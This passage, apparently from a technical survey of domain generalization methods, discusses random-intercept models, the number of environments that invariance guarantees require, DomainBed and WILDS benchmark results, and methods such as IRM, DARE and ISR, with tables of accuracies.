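The methods described so far assume that some relation between inputs and label is the same in every environment. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* drops this assumption and allows the environment to affect the label directly. Its goal is low average risk over new environments drawn from the same population as the training environments.

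The proposed method is a random-intercept model. A neural network computes a score from the input, and each environment adds its own constant, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. For pneumonia, the constant could represent how readily a hospital makes the diagnosis. Training estimates the network and the variance of the constants together. In a new hospital the constant is unknown, so the model averages over its possible values.

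The average risk has three parts:

- a part that no predictor can remove, because the input does not fully reveal the environment's effect;
- the information about the label that is lost when the representation compresses the input;
- the error of the head, given the representation.

An invariant representation can have a large second part. Suppose that each environment has a number e, and

Z₁ = e + noise,  Z₂ = e + noise,  Y = Z₁ + e + noise,

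where e and all the noise terms are independent with variance 1. No linear feature has the same relation to Y in every environment. The predictor Ŷ = Z₁ has a mean squared error of 2, and the best predictor that uses only Z₁ has an error of 1.5. Using Z₂ as well reduces it to 1.33, even though Z₂ has no effect on Y, because Z₂ contains information about e.

The paper expresses this trade-off as an inequality. A random-intercept representation loses less information than one trained for invariance exactly when the extra information it keeps about the label within environments exceeds the extra dependence it leaves between label and environment.

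This argument favours using environment-related information, but not necessarily the random-intercept model. With enough environments, pooled maximum-likelihood training also targets the average relation between input and label. The random-intercept model assumes that an environment's constant is independent of its inputs, which is false in the example. With many observations per environment, a linear random-intercept model would put a weight of 1 on Z₁ and 0 on Z₂, and its error would be 2. The paper nevertheless reports that its method came close to the lowest possible risk in simulations of this design and did better than ERM, so the result may depend on the variances and sample sizes.

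The random-intercept model had the highest accuracy on tumour images from new hospitals and on four tasks predicting the activity of new types of molecule. On one of the molecular tasks it reached 90.8%, compared with 86.2% for IRM and 81.0% for ERM. On two others its accuracy was the same to three decimal places in every repetition. A model that always predicted the more common class would also produce this pattern, so on those two tasks the lower errors in its predicted probabilities are better evidence than its accuracy.

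More environments give a better estimate of how much the constants vary, but they don't reduce the first part of the risk. The guarantee also doesn't cover the worst environment. In the example, if Z₂ equaled −e plus noise in a new hospital, the best predictor on average would lose the benefit of using Z₂, and its error would grow with the square of e.

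## How do the guarantees compare with results on real data?

Most tests of these methods use photographs and a pretrained neural network, ResNet-50, which turns each image into 2,048 features before a final linear layer makes the prediction. If these features are the input of a linear model, then d = 2,048 and Theorem 9 requires

m > 2,048 − r + 2,048/r.

The right-hand side is 2.0005 for a representation of rank 2,047 and 3.001 for one of rank 2,046. Three training environments therefore meet the condition on their number only if the rank is at least 2,047, so the guarantee can apply only to representations that discard at most one direction. For a representation that discards half of the directions, the condition requires 1,027 environments.

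Few benchmarks come close to that number. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) holds out one environment of each dataset for testing, which leaves three to five training environments for most photograph datasets. Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides for detecting tumours, covers five hospitals, and models train on three of them (*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, 2025). The last column of the table follows from the m − 2 rule.

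| Benchmark | What an environment is | Total | In training | Directions that the count allows discarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Artistic style | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Office-Home | Image style | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| VLCS | Source dataset | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Terra Incognita | Camera-trap location | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| DomainNet | Image style | 6 | 5 | 3 |

Reducing the features to their 50 main components would not change these limits. Other datasets in WILDS, the collection that includes Camelyon17, have far more environments. In iWildCam, for example, each camera trap is an environment. But even with 200 environments, the guarantees would cover discarding at most 198 of the 2,048 directions.

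General position is only a sufficient condition, and some methods need fewer environments. PACS has seven classes, so ISR-Multiclass could remove up to 14 spurious directions with three training environments. ISR-Cov needs only two environments, however many spurious directions there are. Both methods' guarantees depend on assumptions about the invariant features that may not hold for photographs.

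### DomainBed

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released a test suite called DomainBed and used it to compare nine algorithms on seven image datasets under identical conditions. They had noticed that papers often compared a new method with a poorly tuned version of ERM, or did not explain how they had chosen their settings. They tried 20 random settings for each algorithm and test environment and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

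They used three rules to choose among the settings. The first picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training environments. The second cross-validates, leaving out one training environment at a time. The third uses labelled images from the test environment, which an engineer would not have in practice. The table gives average accuracies in the test environments.

| Selection rule | ERM, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
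|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave one training environment out | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Images from the test environment | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No algorithm beat ERM by more than one point on average under any of the rules. Carefully tuned ERM also outperformed all earlier published results on the four datasets for which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list them. They suspect that this is due to the larger network, the random cropping and recolouring of the training images, and the tuning, and they add that the same changes might improve competing methods.

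The Colored MNIST results fit the theory better than the averages suggest. IRM is almost 12 points ahead of ERM there, but only when settings are chosen using the test environment. Choosing them on validation images from the training environments favours models that use colour, since colour is more accurate than the digit in those environments. Colored MNIST has only three environments, so cross-validation, which sets one aside for testing and another for validation, trains each model on a single environment and gives IRM nothing to compare. On the datasets with four environments, cross-validation leaves two for training, which is too few under Theorem 9's environment count to discard any directions.

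Without Colored MNIST, IRM trails ERM by 1.8 points under the third rule instead of leading slightly. Most of IRM's deficit under the first rule comes from DomainNet, where IRM scores 35.7% and ERM scores 41.2%. On the other datasets the two methods are within about a point of each other.

### Where the comparison stands in 2025 and 2026

The basic finding has held up. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies that found no method consistently better than ERM on DomainBed and WILDS.

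Results differ on datasets that researchers chose for their strong spurious correlations. The table shows the worst-group accuracies that Zhou and colleagues published in 2026 for CelebA and Waterbirds. GroupDRO minimises the largest loss over groups defined in advance, such as waterbirds photographed on land.

| Dataset | Spurious correlation in training | ERM | IRM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
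| CelebA | Strong | 76% | 82% | 85% |
| CelebA | Removed | 89% | 90% | 91% |
| Waterbirds | Strong | 68% | 74% | 79% |
| Waterbirds | Removed | 84% | 86% | 87% |

IRM leads ERM by six points when there is a strong spurious correlation, and by one or two otherwise. This is roughly what we would expect if IRM reduces reliance on spurious features. But GroupDRO, which has no invariance constraint, does better than IRM in every row. Both datasets test models on the same groups that occur in training, so a method can do well by giving more weight to rare groups, without extrapolating to new environments. The results are therefore weak evidence about OOD risk.

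Several explanations could account for the ties on DomainBed, and more than one may be true. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) proposes splitting a method's error into separate components because a single accuracy figure is not enough to distinguish between such explanations.

### Do the benchmarks penalise spurious features?

A benchmark can show the advantage of an invariant predictor only if using spurious features lowers accuracy in the test environment. Many benchmarks may not meet this condition. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remarked that in all their datasets except Colored MNIST, the environment changes what the images look like but probably not how they relate to the labels. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) makes the same point about VLCS and the older Office dataset, where environment-specific features do not correlate with the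 classes. If a feature carries no information about the label in training, ERM gains little from using it, and an invariance constraint has little to remove.

*Spawrious* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of benchmark. Datasets such as FMoW, the satellite images in WILDS, test on images from new conditions (later years, for FMoW) but do not reverse the correlations found in training. Waterbirds and CelebA have strong spurious correlations but no unseen environments. Colored MNIST has both but is a toy problem. The theorems in the earlier sections concern spurious correlations that change in unseen environments, so most benchmarks with real photographs do not test them directly.

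The difference may not show if the correlation only weakens. In the worked example for the Gaussian classification model, the false feature p · Z₂ has mean 0.45 and variance 1 in one training environment. If a test environment has the same variance but a different mean, the accuracies are as follows.

| Mean of p · Z₂ in the test | Z₁ only | Z₁ and p · Z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 84.1% | 86.3% |
| 0.30 | 84.1% | 85.0% |
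| 0.10 | 84.1% | 83.0% |
| −0.45 | 84.1% | 76.7% |

The classifier that uses the spurious feature remains more accurate until the mean falls below 0.21, less than half its training value. A benchmark with a milder shift would therefore rank this classifier higher, even though the other has better worst-case performance.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features. They show that when these conditions hold, accuracy on the line disappears. This is the pattern in which, across many models, higher accuracy on data like the training data usually goes with higher accuracy in the test environments. Other researchers had taken the pattern as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare. Salaudeen, Chiou and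 colleagues audited the leading datasets and found that most show the pattern, which suggests that these datasets are unsuitable for testing robustness to spurious correlations.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model for detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays. Many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that looks for the tube could be accurate on similar data and still miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients. The article recommends not averaging results across datasets and choosing benchmarks without accuracy on the line, the pattern in which models that are more accurate on the training distribution are also more accurate on new ones.

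### Failures hidden in the average

Spurious correlations may also matter for only some of the test images. Salaudeen and colleagues developed OODSelect to look for such images. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset, with different architectures, initial weights and settings, and recorded which test images each model classified correctly. OODSelect searches for a subset of a given size on which the correlation across models between training-environment accuracy and test accuracy is as low as possible. The table gives the largest subset for which this correlation was about −0.3 or lower.

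| Dataset | Test examples | Largest such subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments (text) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, fifth hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, fourth hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation is 0.86 over the whole test set but −0.60 on the subset. Models that do better on the training hospitals therefore tend to do worse on most of the test patients, despite the positive correlation overall.

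A search over so many possible subsets could find a negative correlation by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues used separate models to choose the subset and to measure the correlation. Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation, and subsets of the most frequently misclassified images had a weak one, so OODSelect does not simply pick the hardest images. The subsets it selects also make some sense to a human observer. In Terra Incognita, the selected photographs include partly hidden bobcats and infrared images, while the rest look more like the training data.

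These results suggest that the spurious correlations are real but hidden by the benchmark averages. They do not show that an invariance method would do better than ERM on the selected images, because whatever helps on the training environments and hurts on these images could be a feature that no available environment reveals as spurious.

Experiments with controlled correlations support the same explanation. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial correlations to medical data and reversed them in the test data. Invariance methods and related methods beat ERM significantly only when the added correlation was extreme, and even then they did much worse than a model trained on data without the added correlation. The choice of benchmark therefore explains some of the ties with ERM, but it doesn't explain why these methods still perform poorly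 when the benchmark penalises the use of spurious features.

### Too few environments, or too similar

The environment counts suggest another explanation, that the benchmarks have too few environments for the number of spurious features. Zhou and colleagues similarly argue that Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds each have a few spurious signals that vary strongly, whereas the shifts in DomainBed are high-dimensional and subtle.

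Adding environments doesn't help much if they are all alike. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) adds a fourth environment to Colored MNIST in two ways. In the first version, the new environment's colour correlation has the same direction as in most of the others, and the baseline methods' worst-case accuracy stays far below their median. In the second, the new environment reverses the correlation, and the worst case comes much closer to the median.

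In the two-bit model of Colored MNIST with its usual label noise, any two different correlations are enough for exact IRM, even if both have the same sign. In theory, the reversed environment should therefore be unnecessary. But it helps a great deal in experiments, which suggests that practical methods do not fully use the smaller differences between environments.

Benchmark designers don't agree on which differences are desirable. *NICO++* (2023) measures two kinds of shift in several image benchmarks: changes in the inputs, and changes in the rule that connects inputs to labels. It presents its own dataset as better because the inputs change a lot while the rule changes very little. But when the rule changes so little, the entire input is nearly an invariant representation, so the IRM constraint excludes few predictors. This makes the dataset a poor test of the theorems about invariance,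 though it may be a good test of whether a network recognises objects in unfamiliar settings.

An engineer can also try to construct better environments. In *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025) point out that finding spurious correlations requires suitable environments, but choosing those environments requires knowing which correlations are spurious. Their method learns a distribution over transformations, such as changes in colour or background, and treats each transformation as an environment. They report better worst-case accuracy on standard benchmarks. The engineer still has to supply the possible transformations, and if one of them reverses the spurious correlation, training already covers the difficult case.

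### Does ERM already learn the right features?

The methods might also fail because they try to learn the features and the head at the same time. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, tested whether the features or the head caused the failure. They trained a ResNet-50 with ERM on the training environments of several DomainBed datasets, then froze its features and fitted a new linear head on labelled images from all the environments, including the test environment but excluding the images used for the final evaluation.

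The new head, trained with access to the test environment, improved accuracy by about 10 to 15 points over the best existing methods. It usually did about as well as a whole network trained with the same access, though it was about five points behind on a few environments. The features from ERM therefore contained most of the information needed in the test environment. Pretraining alone doesn't explain this, because a head trained with the same access did not do well on features from a network that was pretrained but not trained on the benchmark's training environments.

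Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that learning a robust head is a bigger obstacle than learning features. But the cheating head can use any correlation that holds in the test environment, including spurious ones, so its accuracy does not show that the learned features include the invariant ones or that an invariant head would do as well. More importantly, the cheating head is trained on labels from the test environment, which the identifiability theorems do without. The experiment therefore shows that a good head exists, but not whether the training environments are enough to find it, which is what the theorems are about.

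The same paper compares methods that use only the training environments. Each method fits a linear head on the same frozen features. The table shows the paper's results, averaged over the test environments of each dataset.

| Method | Office-Home | PACS | VLCS | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.0% | 83.9% | 77.9% | 40.1% |
| Reweighted ERM | 67.0% | 84.0% | 78.1% | 41.9% |
| IRM | 67.0% | 84.1% | 77.6% | 42.0% |
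| DARE | 69.2% | 84.9% | 77.7% | 42.4% |

On DomainNet, IRM is now about two points ahead of ERM. In DomainBed, where it trained the whole network, it was more than five points behind. The two studies differ in other ways, but the change supports the view that optimisation causes some of IRM's failures. The gain may not come from invariance, because ERM with reweighted data has no invariance constraint and its average is within half a point of IRM's on all four datasets.

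### Domain-adjusted regression

DARE (domain-adjusted regression), the method Rosenfeld and colleagues propose, keeps features that vary between environments. It rescales each environment's features to be uncorrelated with variance 1, then fits one linear head to all the rescaled data. A constraint makes the head assign equal probabilities to all classes at each environment's average feature vector, so that a shift in the average does not affect predictions. In a new environment, DARE uses the average of the training environments' rescalings.

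In the underlying model, every environment applies its own linear transformation to a shared set of features. If the environments' averages vary in q directions, q training environments are enough for DARE to find the best predictor that ignores those directions. ISR-Mean needs one more environment because it uses differences between averages.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also bound the excess risk when there are fewer environments, and this bound scales with the square root of R/m. Here R is the effective rank, the total variance of the averages divided by their largest variance in any one direction. R can be close to 1 even when q is large, so the bound could be useful for benchmarks with three environments. However, the bound as stated also divides by the smallest gap between consecutive eigenvalues of the averages' covariance matrix. That gap is zero whenever there are at least two invariant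 directions, so its definition presumably needs to leave out the repeated zeros.

Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that DARE has the lowest possible worst-case risk over a certain set of new environments. If the environments share an exactly invariant subspace, this worst-case excess risk is

(1 + ρ²)‖β‖²,

where β contains the true coefficients and ρ is the greatest allowed length of the new environment's average. Always predicting zero has the same worst-case excess risk. The theorem therefore doesn't explain DARE's advantage of about three points over ERM on Office-Home. The constraint can't explain all of it either, because with three environments it removes at most three of the 2,048 directions. Rosenfeld and colleagues report that performance falls without the constraint and also without the rescaling. They also found that the average of the training rescalings was close to the correct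 one for the test environment, which is an empirical fact about these datasets and could be false elsewhere.

### ISR as post-processing

Wang and colleagues applied their subspace methods to the features of trained networks, replacing only the last layer. Besides Waterbirds and CelebA, they used MultiNLI, a text dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence contradicts another. The spurious feature in MultiNLI is the presence of negative words such as "never". The table shows worst-group accuracy for ERM-trained networks with the original last layer and with each replacement. The last column shows results for a network trained with GroupDRO from the start.

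| Dataset | ERM | ERM with ISR-Mean | ERM with ISR-Cov | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.9% | 76.1% | 82.5% | 90.8% |
| CelebA | 46.4% | 55.4% | 79.7% | 88.2% |
| MultiNLI | 66.0% | 72.6% | 74.2% | 78.4% |

These are large gains for such a simple procedure, but average accuracy sometimes falls, as it did from 95.1% to 90.1% with ISR-Cov on CelebA. ISR-Mean and ISR-Cov both did worse than GroupDRO. Applying them to a GroupDRO network changed little on Waterbirds, where ISR-Mean lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.4 points. On CelebA, they improved GroupDRO by two to three points.

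The theory predicts part of this pattern. Because each dataset has only two environments, ISR-Mean can remove only one direction in the binary tasks, whereas ISR-Cov can remove any number of directions whose variances differ between the environments. ISR-Cov did better, as expected if the background of a photograph affects several features.

However, these environments give the methods unusually direct information, because Wang and colleagues define them by the spurious attribute itself. In Waterbirds, all the photographs with water backgrounds form one environment and all those with land backgrounds form the other. Someone must therefore have already identified and labelled the spurious feature. Wang and colleagues show that labels for part of the data can be enough. With environment labels for 10% of the Waterbirds training images, ISR-Mean still reached 73.4% on the worst group, and with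 labels for half of them ISR-Cov reached 80.9%.

The same environments would suit IRM less well. Waterbirds are common in the water environment and rare in the land one, so for a bird that is hard to recognise, the probability that it is a waterbird depends on the environment even if the model ignores the background. The correct features could then fail IRM's condition. ISR-Mean and ISR-Cov compare images with the same label, so how common each label is does not affect them.

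In their 2023 follow-up paper, Wang and colleagues discuss these results alongside other work on refitting, including a study by Kirichenko and others in which retraining only the last layer on balanced data matched or outperformed GroupDRO. This success doesn't depend on an identifiability theorem, because balanced data directly break the correlation between background and label that would otherwise lead ordinary training to use the background.

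### What pretraining changes

Large pretrained models complicate these comparisons because their training data may already include something like the test environment. If a network saw many sketches during pretraining, a benchmark that tests it on sketches is not really testing it on a new environment. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) calls this information leakage. Because datasets such as PACS and VLCS are too small to train a network from scratch, the paper recommends starting from self-supervised weights, which come from pretraining without human labels. It also recommends using several test environments.

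In the theory's terms, pretraining could supply the diversity that three environments lack. It could also help ERM and invariance methods equally, which would make their results more similar. But if wide coverage were enough, a model pretrained on a very large variety of images should not need protection against spurious backgrounds.

In 2022, Wang and colleagues tested CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions from the web. They froze its ViT-B/32 version, fitted linear heads for the Waterbirds dataset, and measured accuracy on the worst group.

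| Data for the linear head | Ordinary head | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.0% | 71.8% | 55.8% |
| Reweighted | 82.5% | 85.1% | 83.3% |

The ordinary head was barely better than guessing on the worst group, even though CLIP had seen a huge variety of backgrounds. Pretraining had produced features for both birds and backgrounds, and the head used whichever ones predicted the label in the small training set. Reweighting the data or applying ISR-Mean helped a great deal without changing the features. ISR-Mean did better than ISR-Cov, the reverse of the result for ResNet-50. This may be because the two backgrounds differ more in the means of their CLIP features than in the variances, but the theory gives no way to predict which moments will be more informative.

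CLIP ViT-B/32 is a small model by 2026 standards, so these figures do not show how often current models make the same mistake. Newer models may have better features, but the argument about the head still applies whenever someone fits a new classifier to a small dataset with a spurious correlation. Stanford HAI reports that Salaudeen, Koyejo and their co-authors found spurious correlations in CivilComments, a text dataset, and concluded that researchers should test language models for them too.

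Neither the environment counts nor the invariance theorems explain why plain ERM does so well on some new environments. In DomainBed, a pretrained network fine-tuned with ERM on the photographs, paintings and cartoons in PACS correctly classified 79.1% of the sketches across seven classes. Pretraining and data augmentation probably account for much of this accuracy. The theorems take the features as given, so they explain little about why training produces features that work on a new style of image.

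### Has anyone measured general position on learned features?

Nobody seems to have tested whether learned features satisfy linear general position. The closest measurement is Zhou and colleagues' diagnostic, which is the median range, across environments, of the learned features' correlations with the label. The table gives its values and IRM's accuracy on the worst group.

| Dataset | Setting | Median range | IRM, worst group |
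|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Low diversity | 0.12 | 61% |
| Colored MNIST | High diversity | 0.45 | 84% |
| CelebA | Strong spurious correlation | 0.18 | 82% |
| CelebA | Correlation removed | 0.38 | 90% |
| Waterbirds | Strong spurious correlation | 0.22 | 74% |
| Waterbirds | Correlation removed | 0.42 | 86% |

In all three datasets, accuracy is higher where the range is larger. But each dataset provides only two settings, and the easier task accounts for some of the difference in CelebA and Waterbirds. The median range, like γ, is a single number, so it does not measure how many independent directions vary.

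Measuring the rank would take little computation. An engineer could apply the earlier gradient check, with squared error, to a linear head trained on frozen features, then compute the singular values of the matrix whose rows are the gradients. With three environments, the second singular value should be close to zero compared with the first. Repeating the calculation on random splits of a single environment would show how large the second value can be from sampling noise alone.

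If the second singular value were clearly larger than this, the engineer would know that three environments cannot certify the head, however high its test accuracy. A small value would be harder to interpret, because general position could still fail at some other predictor and class labels do not fit the theorem's linear model with additive noise. Publishing the singular values alongside benchmark accuracies would still show whether the training environments differ in one direction or several, which cannot be determined from the number of environments alone.
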